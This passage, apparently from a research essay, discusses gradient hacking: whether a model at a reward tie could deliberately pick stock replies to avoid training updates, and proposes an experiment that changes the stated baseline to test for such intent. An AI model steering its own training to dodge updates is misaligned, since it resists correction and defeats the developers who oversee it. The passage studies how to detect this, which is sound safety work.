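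In the exchange with Dai, Christiano made the related point that a system that hacked its grading process to give itself zero loss would stop receiving updates, but gradient descent wouldn't optimize for that behavior. If a model did behave this way, the lack of further updates would explain why the behavior persisted, but it wouldn't explain why it began or show whether the model intended it.

A tie is still a convenient place for deliberate gradient hacking. Ngo suggests that a model at a saddle point of the loss, where the average gradient is zero, might choose whichever output sends training in the direction it prefers. In the stock-reply tie, a model that understood the situation could switch to giving only stock replies from one episode to the next, and so avoid training without losing reward. SGD would need well over 100,000 updates at $h=0.1$ to reduce attempts from half of all replies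 to 1 percent, even if it had the preference for small updates that the held-tie experiment would test for.

A fast change in behavior would not prove intention, because ordinary training can also change behavior quickly. A better test would give the model information about its training while keeping the training the same. With a baseline of 0.5, the stock reply causes no update, but with a baseline of 0, only a wrong attempt leaves the model unchanged. If a model were trying to avoid updates, telling it that the baseline was now 0 should make it switch from stock replies to deliberate mistakes, even though these earn less. A model that gave stock replies only because of noise in training should not switch. The experimenter would need to compare the effect of this statement with that of an equally prominent but irrelevant one.
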